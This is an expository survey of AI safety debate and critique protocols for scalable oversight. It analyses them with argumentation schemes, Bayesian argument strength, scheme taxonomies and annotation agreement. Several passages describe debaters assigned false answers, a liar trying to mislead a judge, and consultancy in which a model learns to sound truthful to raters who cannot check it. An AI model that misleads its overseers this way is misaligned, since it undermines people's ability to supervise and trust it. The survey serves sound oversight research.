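# Does AI debate give judges new arguments? Testing debate and critique with argumentation schemes

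## Debate, critique and argumentation schemes

In AI safety, debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, human or machine, picks one. Critique is simpler. A model states what is wrong with an answer, and the judge takes the objection into account. Researchers proposed both to help people supervise AI systems on work that people cannot fully check. Either can help only if it gives the judge something the judge didn't already have, and even a long transcript may not do that. Argumentation schemes, the patterns of everyday reasoning that philosophers have catalogued, are one way to examine what each turn adds.

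### The oversight problem

Researchers call the underlying difficulty scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of it. Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training AI models. Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A supervisor may therefore lack time or ability, and often lacks both. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems, on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them for errors within a day. Nobody read all 722 in that day, and few people are competent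 to read any one of them.

Debate is one of several proposed remedies, none of which has a long record. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether debate and the other proposals work on open-ended research tasks.

### The proposal of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a game between two agents. Both agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge, who sees the question, both answers and all the statements, decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither agent benefits from going easy on its opponent. The agents learn by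 self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which copies of a model compete and training strengthens whatever wins. The debate is used to train the agents, so once training is over, a user can take the opening answer without running a debate.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting, but they give a reason to expect it. In a game they played informally, two players see a photograph of a cat and the judge does not. Each player may reveal a single pixel. The honest player draws a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. The liar, who must claim the animal is a dog, replies that the green is a blade of grass. But a blade of grass should also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another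 story to cover that. A lie has to fit all the surrounding facts, so the honest player can refute it by finding one that it doesn't fit. The honest player usually won. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), adds that players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance.

A second example, about holidays, shows more directly what a debate should contain. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The agents never list everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches, the season or the existence of Hawaii. Strong players follow a single line of argument and need to defeat only one of the opponent's points. An agent that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through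 has conceded. In this kind of debate, each turn should make a claim that overturns the previous one, and repetition wastes a turn. The proposal therefore offers depth along one line of argument and much less breadth.

The mathematical support comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Let $H$ be a judge capable only of quick (polynomial-time) computations. Alone, $H$ can settle the questions in the class P. If one agent supplies a supporting argument $x$ for $H$ to check, the reach grows to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Add an opponent who may reply with any $y$, and a claim about question $q$ stands when

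$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y),$$

that is, when some argument survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which computer scientists believe to be far larger than NP.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes there are up to a very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. The judge only has to add and subtract until a single number is left, which takes about $n$ halvings for a range of $2^n$ numbers, and then test whether that number is prime.

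Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. Human judges may believe the side they already agreed with. Many real questions also require adding up several weak pieces of evidence, and a single line of argument is poorly suited to that.

Their one formal experiment used no language. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole digit took turns choosing them, one of them arguing for a false label fixed in advance. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, so they gave the judge only selected evidence. The result gives considerable support to adversarial selection, but the experiment did not test whether verbal argument adds to it.

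Experiments with text have mostly kept the proposed debate format but changed one rule. In the proposal, each agent picks its own answer, so none has to lie. In experiments, researchers usually assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did this with questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not, a set-up known as information asymmetry. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation, so a round exposed at most 1.8% of an average story. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid no text and instead used debaters more capable than their judges. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers also required each debater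 to argue consistently from a broader stance, because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position and express the same content in different words.

### Consultancy, critique and multi-agent debate

Researchers need a comparison without an opponent to find out what the opponent contributes. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single AI (or human) expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may question the expert before deciding. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that each round could contain as much argument and quotation as a debate round. They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful.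 If judges do better in debate than in consultancy, that is therefore evidence that the opponent helps, but it does not show how. The opponent may bring a new quotation or claim, or may only make the judge more suspicious.

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by starting with plain answers and then adding critique. If a person cannot judge an answer, a model can point out its flaws. But a flaw may also be hard to judge, and the criticism may have flaws of its own, so someone should be able to reply to the critic, and someone else to that reply. Critique stops after the first objection. The critic has no rival answer to defend and nobody replies, so critique is easy to run, but the judge must decide without help whether the objection is sound.

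Despite the shared name, multi-agent debate has a different purpose from debate before a judge. Several models exchange and revise answers to reach a joint one. In the version described in *ARLArena* (2026), an odd number of agents first answer independently. If more than half agree, the procedure ends. Otherwise, each agent sees the distinct answers and reasoning from the previous round, then proposes a new answer or adopts a peer's. The rounds continue until a majority forms or a set limit is reached. There is no outside judge, and no agent has a side to defend. The characteristic danger, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), is that the agents can converge on a wrong consensus under social pressure. In the formal model of *Debate or Vote* (2025), an agent updates its belief using only a count of its neighbours' answers. Findings about this procedure carry over poorly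 to debate before a judge, who is supposed to respond to reasons.

### Schemes and critical questions

An argumentation scheme is a recurring pattern of reasoning with typical premises and a typical conclusion. Arguing from an analogy is one such pattern, arguing from bad consequences another. Any particular argument that follows the pattern is an instance of the scheme. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, examines argument from expert opinion, which has this form:

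- Major premise: source E is an expert in a subject domain that includes proposition A.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

The pattern is reasonable and also fallible. People cannot do without experts, and experts are sometimes wrong. Each scheme therefore comes with critical questions, which show where an argument of that pattern can fail. Walton gives six for expert opinion:

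- Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
- Field: is E an expert in the field to which A belongs?
- Opinion: what did E assert that implies A?
- Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
- Consistency: does A fit with what other experts assert?
- Backup evidence: does E have evidence for the assertion?

An argument of this kind holds only provisionally. If the arguer cannot answer a critical question, the listener no longer has to accept the conclusion, even if both premises are true. Walton explains this with a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock. Suppose an object looks red, and someone points out that a red lamp is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. The remark undercuts the inference, whereas proof that the object is white would rebut the conclusion. The six critical questions also differ in force. In Carneades,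 a computer program Walton uses to evaluate arguments, the arguer must produce backup evidence whenever someone asks for it, but a doubt about the expert's honesty has no effect until the doubter gives grounds for it.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that each argumentation scheme has its own critical questions, so an arguer who chooses a scheme also chooses which objections they must answer. This is useful for studying debates because the judge has different things to check when a debater changes scheme.

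### Four senses of "new"

Many old window panes are thicker at the bottom than at the top. Suppose a judge must decide whether this is because the glass flowed downwards. The judge's only exhibit is an article by the American Ceramic Society on medieval glass, and a debater argues as follows.

> John Mauro, a specialist in glass, has found that medieval window glass flows by at most about one nanometre in a billion years, so flow did not thicken the panes.

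This is a good argument from expert opinion. Mauro is a professor of materials science who spent 18 years at the glass manufacturer Corning, according to Penn State's *Researcher uses Westminster Abbey windows to shine light on glass myth*, and the figure comes from measurements and calculations for a medieval glass composition. The debater now has another turn.

A debater could argue that a leading authority has ruled out flow, because even a billion years would move the glass by only a millionth of a millimetre. This changes the unit and the words but keeps the same claim, scheme and evidence, so it is *new wording*. It may help a judge who didn't know what a nanometre was to understand the argument better, but it gives the conclusion no more support.

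The debater could instead take a different assertion by Mauro from the exhibit. Medieval glaziers cut panes from spun discs of uneven thickness, and Mauro thinks it natural that they set the thick edge at the bottom, where it looks more stable. This is a *new claim*, a proposition that no earlier argument stated or plainly implied, although the scheme is still expert opinion and the judge already had the article. The claim is useful because it explains the thick edges without any flow. But it is weaker than the opening argument on the field question, because Mauro's expertise is in the physics of glass and this is a guess about the habits of medieval craftsmen.

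A *new scheme* puts evidence the judge already has into a different pattern of reasoning. According to the exhibit, the Westminster Abbey glass that Mauro's team used as its basis dates to 1268. If flow had thickened such panes, the glass would have moved a measurable distance. At the stated rate it has moved less than a millionth of a nanometre since then, so the hypothesis fails. The debater is now reasoning from a failed prediction, and the judge should ask whether the hypothesis really requires that much movement and whether the rate holds for other old glass. (Mauro's answer to the second question is that only a dramatic change in composition would change the result.) The calculation also adds a new claim, the distance moved since 1268. New schemes usually bring new claims because they need their own premises, but a debater can easily make a new claim under an old scheme.

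Finally, the debater can cite another expert. *Analysis shatters cathedral glass myth* (Wu, 1998) reports that Edgar Zanotto, of the Federal University of São Carlos in Brazil, calculated that cathedral glass would need a period "well beyond the age of the universe" to thicken noticeably. This is again an argument from expert opinion, but it gives the judge *new evidence*, meaning a source, measurement or passage that was not available earlier in the exchange. Zanotto's work is some twenty years older than Mauro's, but it counts as new because the judge has not yet seen it. It lets the debater answer the consistency question. New evidence can still be inaccurate in some respects. According to Penn State, earlier work relied on modern glass compositions, and Mauro's team found that the previous science was off by 16 orders of magnitude, though the conclusion about the windows still held.

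The four senses are easiest to tell apart when a piece of evidence is wrong. If Mauro's flow rate were badly mistaken, the original argument would fail, and so would the reworded version and the calculation from 1268, even though that calculation uses a different scheme. A judge who counted the calculation as a second, independent reason would have counted one measurement twice. Zanotto's result and the remark about glaziers would be unaffected, though the remark may carry little weight. A transcript may therefore use many schemes and still give the judge only one thing to rely on, or give several while using a single scheme. Which of these kinds of newness does debate supply, and which of them change a judge's verdict for good reason?

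## What a scheme taxonomy can show about new arguments

To tell whether a debater has used a new scheme, a researcher needs a list of schemes, and scholars have drawn up several that divide arguments differently. A researcher will usually find more variety in a transcript with a list of sixty schemes than with a list of four. On any list, new schemes become rarer as a debate goes on, even when the debaters still have plenty to say.

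### Three ways to sort an argument

Computer scientists have mostly adopted the catalogue that Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno published in 2008. It grew out of arguments that Walton collected from magazines, newspapers and logic textbooks to discuss in class. He worked out the patterns behind them, as he describes in *Argumentation Schemes and their Application in Argument Mining*. The catalogue has about sixty main schemes, or 96 counting subtypes. Its compilers put them into three groups: patterns of reasoning (such as cause to effect), arguments that depend on a source (such as expert opinion), and arguments that apply rules to cases (such as precedent).

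In *Argumentation Schemes*, Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017) later proposed sorting schemes by purpose and means. An argument either recommends or opposes a course of action, or it supports a judgement about how things are. Its force comes either from the subject itself, through causes, definitions or consequences, or from outside, through the standing of whoever makes the claim. The purpose limits the means. For example, good consequences are a reason to do something but not to believe a statement.

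Because the catalogue grew from examples, its schemes overlap. Expert opinion is a special case of another scheme, argument from position to know, which also covers taking a passer-by's directions to City Hall. A slippery slope argument is an argument from negative consequences with a chain of intermediate steps. Walton's example is a 1965 letter in which Richard Nixon warned that losing the war in Vietnam would extinguish free speech throughout the world. Nixon left out the steps, so it is debatable whether the letter contains a slippery slope argument. If a debater repeated Nixon's warning and in the next turn named the countries that would fall one after another, the label would change from negative consequences to slippery slope, even though the debater had only filled in the argument already made.

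Jean Wagemans built the Periodic Table of Arguments from principles instead. Wagemans (2019), in *Four Basic Argument Forms*, treats an argument as one premise and one conclusion, each with a subject and a predicate. The premise can lend its credibility to the conclusion only if the two share exactly one term. The relation between the terms they don't share is the "lever" of the argument. Sometimes the shared term appears only when the analyst adds "is true" to a whole statement, and Wagemans calls those arguments second-order. This gives four forms:

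| Form | Pattern | Example | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order predicate | a is X, because a is Y | The suspect drove fast, because he left rubber on the road | Leaving rubber is an effect of driving fast |
| First-order subject | a is X, because b is X | Cycling on the grass is against the rules, because walking on it is | Cycling is like walking in the eyes of the law |
| Second-order subject | q is true, because r is true | He must be at the pub, because there is no interview today | Either there is an interview or he is at the pub |
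| Second-order predicate | q is true, because q is Z | We use only 10% of our brain, because Einstein said so | Einstein is an authority on what is true |

The analyst then labels the premise and the conclusion as statements of fact, value or policy. This gives nine combinations, so the table has 4 × 9 = 36 main types. *How to identify an argument type?*, a later account, makes the lever a separate parameter, alongside form and substance (the combination of statement types).

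The third classification comes from law. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick sorted the arguments that lawyers give for reading a statute one way rather than another. *An Argumentation Framework for Contested Cases of Statutory Interpretation* (Walton, Sartor and Macagno, 2016) describes his three main categories. Linguistic arguments appeal to the meaning of the words, systemic arguments to the text's place in the legal system, and teleological-evaluative arguments to its aim. MacCormick kept appeals to the lawmaker's intention separate, because arguments from any of the other categories can support a claim about what the lawmaker intended. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested language models as judges of legal disputes and reworked MacCormick's classification into four types: text, purpose, systemic and precedent. They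 concede that four types are coarse and cannot cover every legal argument. Longer lists also differ from one another. *Interpretation, Argumentation, and the Determinacy of Law* (Sartor, 2023) cites one with fourteen kinds of argument and two with eleven.

Someone might argue that cycling on the grass is against the rules because walking on it is. In Walton's catalogue this is an argument from analogy. In the Periodic Table it is a first-order subject argument whose premise and conclusion are both value statements, if legal evaluations count as values. The four legal types don't include analogy as such, so an annotator would have to choose "purpose" if the point is that both activities wear out the turf, or "systemic" if the park's other rules treat walkers and cyclists alike. The arguer might then add that cycling damages the turf the rule exists to protect. Under the four legal types this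 may well be "purpose" again, and so not a new type of argument. In the Periodic Table the arguer has switched from a subject argument to a predicate argument.

Such disagreements are common in real debates. In *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues had experts sort the same 505 inferences from the first Clinton–Trump debate of 2016 by Walton's catalogue and by the Periodic Table. Walton's most frequent scheme, argument from example, occurred 81 times, and those 81 arguments fell into 14 different types of the Periodic Table. Conversely, a debater who cites Einstein and then popular opinion has used two of Walton's schemes but only one of Wagemans' forms.

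A longer list of schemes doesn't guarantee a better analysis. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite arguments with their hidden premises filled in. One version of the system used sixty of Walton's schemes as its guide, while the other used only deduction, induction, abduction (inference to the best explanation) and analogy. An AI grader preferred the sixty-scheme version in 46.5% of the comparisons that were not ties. The extra schemes may still help someone count patterns, but here they evidently did little to reveal an argument's assumptions.

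### Why a finite list fills up

Suppose scheme $i$ has probability $p_i$ of appearing in any one argument. The probability that $n$ independent arguments all lack it is $(1-p_i)^n$. The expected number of different schemes after $n$ arguments is therefore

$$E[S_n] = \sum_i \left(1-(1-p_i)^n\right).$$

If 24 schemes are equally likely, the first 16 arguments in a debate use about 12 of them on average, and the next 16 add only about 6 more. The rate of new schemes halves in the second half of the debate because the debaters have already used many of the schemes. This would happen even if each of the 32 arguments contained a claim and a source that were new to the judge.

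The absence of new schemes is therefore weak evidence of repetition. After 16 arguments in this example, the next one has only about an even chance of using a new scheme. A long run without a new scheme would be stronger evidence. If 12 of the 24 schemes had appeared, the chance that 16 further arguments would include no new scheme would be 1 in 65,536, so the debaters must have narrowed their range. Even then, all 16 arguments could be new, since each might cite a different expert with a separate finding.

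Some schemes are much more common than others. In the presidential debate, annotators found only 38 of Walton's sixty schemes. Argument from cause to effect appeared 48 times, while argument from expert opinion, a favourite of scholars, appeared three times. With the frequencies that Visser and colleagues report, the formula gives about 10 different schemes in the first 16 arguments and about 5 new ones in the next 16. With sixty equally likely schemes, it would give 14 and then 11. A researcher who assumed equal frequencies would therefore find fewer schemes than expected in an ordinary debate and might suspect repetition. A short list has a different problem, because most of its types appear early. With four equally likely types, the first eight arguments contain 3.6 of them on average, so later arguments can add almost no new types.

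The formula also assumes that debaters choose each scheme independently, which they don't. In practical reasoning, for example, someone has a goal, names an action that would achieve it, and concludes that they ought to take the action. One of the critical questions for this scheme is whether the action has side effects. An opponent who answers by naming a harmful one has made an argument from negative consequences, which is a separate scheme. Replying to an argument can therefore bring in new schemes. A purely factual debate question has the opposite effect, because it leaves little use for schemes that recommend actions. A fair baseline would have to come from other debates on similar questions, and it would differ between opening statements and rebuttals.

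An annotator also can't record a pattern that the list lacks. Visser and colleagues labelled such arguments "default inference". They used this label for only 14 of the 505 inferences with Walton's catalogue but for 85 with the Periodic Table, partly because the table is designed for arguments with a single premise and many real arguments have several. Two different unlisted patterns would share the label, so the second would not count as new. If the list has no leftover category, the annotator must put the argument under the nearest heading, which makes an unfamiliar kind of reasoning look familiar. This matters most for the arguments an overseer would most like to know about, such as a form of proof that nobody had thought of before.

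### What one more argument should do to a judge

A count of schemes gives each new label the same value. A theory of how much an argument should change someone's mind is a better guide to what the judge gains. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, propose to use probability theory for this. The judge starts with some degree of belief in a conclusion, and an argument offers evidence for it. Its strength depends on the prior belief and on how much more likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, for a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $e$,

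$$\frac{P(H\mid e)}{P(\neg H\mid e)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(e\mid H)}{P(e\mid \neg H)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a bridge was open or closed on a certain night. A witness testifies that it was open, and such testimony is three times as likely if the bridge was open as if it was closed. The odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 75%. A second witness, equally reliable and independent of the first, raises the odds to 9:1, or 90%. A third such witness raises them to 27:1, or 96%. All three arguments follow the same scheme, argument from witness testimony.

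Now suppose a debater has one witness and states the testimony three times. After the first statement, the debater is just as likely to repeat it whether the bridge was open or closed, so each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the judge should stay at 75%. Counting schemes alone would give both debates the same score.

Many real cases fall in between. Suppose each witness reports an open bridge with probability 0.75 if it was open and 0.25 if it was closed, but there is an even chance that the second witness copied the first. Once the first witness has reported an open bridge, the second will do the same with probability 0.875 if it was open and 0.625 if it was closed. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, and should raise the judge's confidence that the bridge was open from 75% to only 81%. Two experts who read the same faulty report are in this position, even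 if they word their testimony differently.

The Bayesian account also explains why arguments under one scheme differ so much in strength. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) compare a positive argument, that a drug is toxic because a test showed a toxic effect, with a negative one, that it is safe because a test showed none. If the test detects 80% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of harmless ones, then starting from even odds, a positive result makes toxicity 94% likely and a negative result makes safety 83% likely. The negative argument is therefore weaker but still good. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" follows the same negative pattern, but it is very weak because we have no test likely to settle the matter and most people give ghosts a low prior probability. Hahn and Oaksford thus judge each argument's strength by its content,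 whereas under classical logic a whole pattern tends to pass or fail at once.

An argument's source matters as well as its content, and in experiments by Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) the two combined multiplicatively, as Bayes' rule predicts. When researchers assign each debater a side in AI debate, a debater will assert that side's answer whether or not it is true, so the bare assertion has a likelihood ratio of 1. The judge can learn only from what the debater shows or from what the opponent fails to answer. A debater who restates a point instead of answering an objection may even weaken their case, because a skilled debater with a good answer would have given it.

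### Objections to the Bayesian account

Schemes and probabilities are easier to combine than you would expect from Macagno and colleagues' view that the standard Bayesian account doesn't model most everyday arguments adequately. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* (2022) illustrates how to build Walton's critical questions about expert opinion into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that affect one another's probabilities. A doubt about the expert's field or honesty can then lower the weight of the testimony without removing it altogether.

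Estimating the likelihood ratio is a harder problem. The judge of the bridge dispute knew that it was 3, but a person who supervises a system more capable than themselves usually can't tell whether a technical argument deserves a ratio of 3 or 1.1, which is why they hold a debate at all. The judge can still use Bayes' rule to see that a restatement deserves less weight than an independent source, but the rule doesn't provide the expertise needed to estimate the ratio.

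The calculation also assumes an ideal reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion from the available evidence, so pointing out an implication adds nothing. People and language models miss some of those conclusions. In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting game, the real judge needs Bob to point out which half of the range Alice miscounted, which an ideal reasoner would already know. A new scheme that draws a consequence from old evidence, or even a clearer wording, can therefore help a limited judge even though its calculated likelihood ratio is 1. This is a serious objection to any measure that gives credit only for new evidence.

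Hahn and Oaksford don't claim that probability theory is a sufficient account of argument. They add that a discussion still needs rules of procedure, because if one party can silence another, the strongest argument may never be heard. Suppose the bridge dispute had ten witnesses, and a debater who wants the judge to think the bridge was open presents only three who say so. If the judge knows that the debater would do this whenever three such witnesses existed, their testimony should raise the probability that it was open to 68%, not 96%, because three favourable witnesses out of ten are fairly easy to find even if the bridge was closed. If the opponent then calls the other seven, who all say that it was closed, the odds that it was open fall to 1:81, or about 1%. The opponent's witnesses reverse the verdict, although their testimony uses the same scheme as the first three.

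### Variety or one decisive fact

Schemes are useful mainly because each has its own critical questions. If a debater cites three experts who recommend a policy and then argues from practical reasoning, the judge can also ask whether another action would achieve the goal more easily and whether the policy is possible at all. Suppose each of two arguments has a 20% chance of being worthless. The chance that both are worthless is 20% if the same flaw would ruin both, but only 4% if their possible flaws are unrelated. Arguments with unrelated flaws should therefore be valuable to a judge who cannot check any of them in depth.

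But an argument with a new scheme can still fail for the same reason as an earlier one, as the calculation about the Westminster glass showed. Macagno and colleagues derive five arguments from the idea that fever causes fast breathing. A doctor can reason that a patient with a fever must have breathed fast, that a patient who did not breathe fast had no fever, or that one who is breathing fast may have a fever. The first two are deductions that allow for exceptions, and the third is a guess at the best explanation. All of them would fail if fever didn't cause fast breathing. The three independent witnesses to the bridge share a scheme, but one can be wrong even if the others are right.

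A new scheme also isn't always a good one. The catalogue includes personal attacks and appeals to popular opinion because people use them. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998), a critique of an earlier version of the catalogue, points out that common use of a pattern doesn't show that its conclusions are warranted. For example, a debater who switches from citing evidence to attacking the opponent's motives adds a scheme but may make the debate worse.

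One strong fact can also outweigh a varied set of arguments. Five independent arguments under five schemes, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, together raise the odds from 1:1 to 243:1. A time-stamped photograph with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in the other direction brings them down to about 1:4. The photograph falls under argument from sign, one of the most ordinary schemes. This is close to what Irving and colleagues wanted from debate, where a strong player needs to defeat only one of the opponent's points.

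So the value of varied arguments depends on what the judge can check. A verified quotation may settle a debate about a short story, so the judge needs the right passage far more than another kind of reasoning. There may be no such passage in a dispute over a forecast or a research plan, and it then helps to have arguments that can fail in different ways. In both cases, a researcher would need to record each argument's claims and sources as well as its scheme.

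## How reliably people and models identify schemes

To count the schemes in a debate, someone first has to label each argument with its scheme. Trained annotators often choose different labels for the same argument, and models have so far done badly at labeling natural speech. Labeling mistakes tend to make a repetitive debate look varied.

### Agreement between experts

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa. If two annotators agree on a share $p_o$ of the items, and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance given how often each uses each label, then

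$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Visser and colleagues had two trained annotators each label just over half of the 505 inferences from the Clinton–Trump debate, so that both labelled about 50. On these they reached a kappa of 0.72 with Walton's catalogue. Given how often each scheme occurred, they must have agreed on about three arguments in four. They disagreed, for example, on Clinton's proposal to pay for her plans by taxing the wealthy because it was time they paid their fair share. One annotator called this practical reasoning, in which an action serves a goal, and the other called it argument from values, and both readings are defensible.

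With the Periodic Table, kappa was 0.69. Annotators chose each label by making three smaller decisions. On one of these, whether an argument is first-order or second-order, they agreed 98% of the time, but kappa was only 0.66. Kappa can be low despite very few disagreements when one answer is much more common than the other. Almost every argument in the debate was first-order, so two people who nearly always gave that answer would agree on about 94% of the arguments by chance.

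Other projects have reported lower agreement between annotators. *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) reviews several of them. Elena Musi and colleagues used a different taxonomy and got a kappa of 0.1 from annotators with minimal training, then 0.31 after more training and better guidelines. Yi Song and colleagues cut Walton's list to three broad schemes, and their agreement scores still ranged from 0.36 to 0.85.

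The most discouraging figure is a kappa of 0.39, reported in *Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue* (Ruiz-Dolz, Kikteva and Lawrence, 2025). The paper's corpus, QT-Schemes, comes from five episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which politicians and other guests debate the news. Two of the three researchers labelled it themselves with 24 of Walton's schemes, and they must have agreed on roughly half the arguments. They found a scheme for only 441 of the 891 arguments they examined, whereas the annotators of the presidential debate had found one for nearly all of theirs.

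Much of the difficulty in identifying schemes comes from what speakers leave out. An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an enthymeme, and the annotator has to guess the missing part before naming the scheme. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, asked annotators to find enthymemes in 1,482 tweets about Covid-19 and immigration and write out the missing parts, using Walton's schemes as a guide. One tweet says that a vaccine's effect was unproven because Birx says so. The annotator has to add the premise that Birx is in a position to know, but someone who considered Birx an expert could just as well call it an argument from expert opinion.

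Even on the simpler question of whether a tweet contained an enthymeme at all, agreement was only 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two annotators. While Pastor and Oostdijk were developing their guidelines, alpha rose from 0.02 to 0.45 once annotators had to write out each premise and conclusion and had a clear definition of which topics counted. It then fell to 0.31 in the last batch. One annotator's work had got worse in streaks, especially towards the end of a batch, which suggests tiredness more than disagreement about the arguments.

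Before assigning schemes, annotators have to decide whether a sentence gives a reason for a claim or only restates it, and this decision matters even more for measuring repetition. In one Republican debate, Trump said that nobody would be talking about illegal immigration without him, said it again, and added that the subject had been on nobody's mind until he raised it. Visser and colleagues treat several of these statements as rephrasings. An annotator who marked one as a premise would have to give it a scheme, and the restatement would be counted as another argument. Kappa was 0.61 for the whole first stage of annotation, in which four people divided the text and marked the relations between statements. The kappa of 0.72 for schemes covers only the inferences identified in that stage.

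### The Argument Scheme Key

Few annotators can keep sixty schemes in mind, so Visser and colleagues gave their annotators a rough decision tree. *An Online Annotation Assistant for Argument Schemes* (Lawrence, Visser and Reed, 2019) developed it into the Argument Scheme Key, which works like the keys biologists use to identify species. The annotator repeatedly chooses between two descriptions, and each choice rules out some schemes until one is left.

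In the 2016 debate, Clinton argued that people on the terrorist watch list should not be able to buy guns, because anyone too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy a gun. An annotator with the key makes five choices:

1. The argument doesn't depend on a source's opinion or character.
2. Its conclusion is about a course of action.
3. It rests on some motivation for the action other than its outcome.
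4. It compares the action with a similar or alternative one.
5. The comparison is direct, so the scheme is practical reasoning from analogy.

The third choice is open to dispute. Clinton may have meant that a ban would keep guns away from dangerous people, which is an outcome. An annotator who reads the argument that way will end up with a scheme for arguing from consequences, however carefully they make the remaining choices.

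A key makes it easier to find the choice at which two annotators diverged, but small errors accumulate over successive choices. If an annotator gets each choice right 95% of the time, independently, they will reach the right scheme after five choices 77% of the time. At 90% per choice, the figure is 59%. Visser and colleagues got their kappa of 0.72 with the earlier decision tree, and Lawrence and colleagues left testing how well experts and non-experts use the key to later work.

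### What classifiers score

Automatic labelling began with only a few schemes. In 2011 Vanessa Wei Feng and Graeme Hirst built classifiers for the five most common schemes in a collection of arguments whose premises and conclusions were already marked. According to Visser and colleagues, the classifiers were 63% to 91% accurate at telling one scheme from the rest, and 80% to 94% accurate at choosing between two.

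*Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2025) tested seven language models on 686 arguments about ethics from Kialo, a website for structured debates. The arguments covered seven schemes. Some prompts gave only instructions, while others added two examples of each scheme, formal definitions, descriptions written by ChatGPT, or a request to reason step by step.

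Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein (2025), in *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, tested whether the Argument Scheme Key, which helps people, also helps a model. They compared having the model choose directly among four schemes with having it follow a shortened key of three questions, using both the Kialo arguments and the Clinton–Trump corpus. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues tested models on one *Question Time* episode and used the other four for training and examples.

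All three studies report macro F1. The F1 score for a scheme combines precision (the share of arguments given that label that actually use the scheme) and recall (the share of arguments using the scheme that were given the label). Macro F1 averages the scores over all schemes, so a rare scheme counts as much as a common one.

| Material | Labels | Best macro F1 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated arguments that follow Walton's templates | 4 schemes | 1.00 | Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues |
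| Kialo, the same schemes | 4 schemes | 0.72 | Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues |
| Kialo, all arguments | 7 schemes | 0.65 | Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues |
| Kialo, enthymemes only | 7 schemes | 0.62 | Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues |
| Clinton–Trump debate | 4 schemes | 0.44 | Heinrich and colleagues |
| *Question Time* | 8 families of schemes | 0.62 | Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues |
| *Question Time* | 24 schemes | 0.29 | Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues |

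Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on Kialo, reaching 0.65 when given two examples of each scheme and ChatGPT's descriptions. Without the examples, its score fell to 0.54. With bare instructions, asking it to reason step by step lowered its score from 0.56 to 0.50. The two smallest models, from the Mistral and Llama families, never scored above 0.40. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also wrote the steps of the Argument Scheme Key into the prompt, but found no meaningful improvement.

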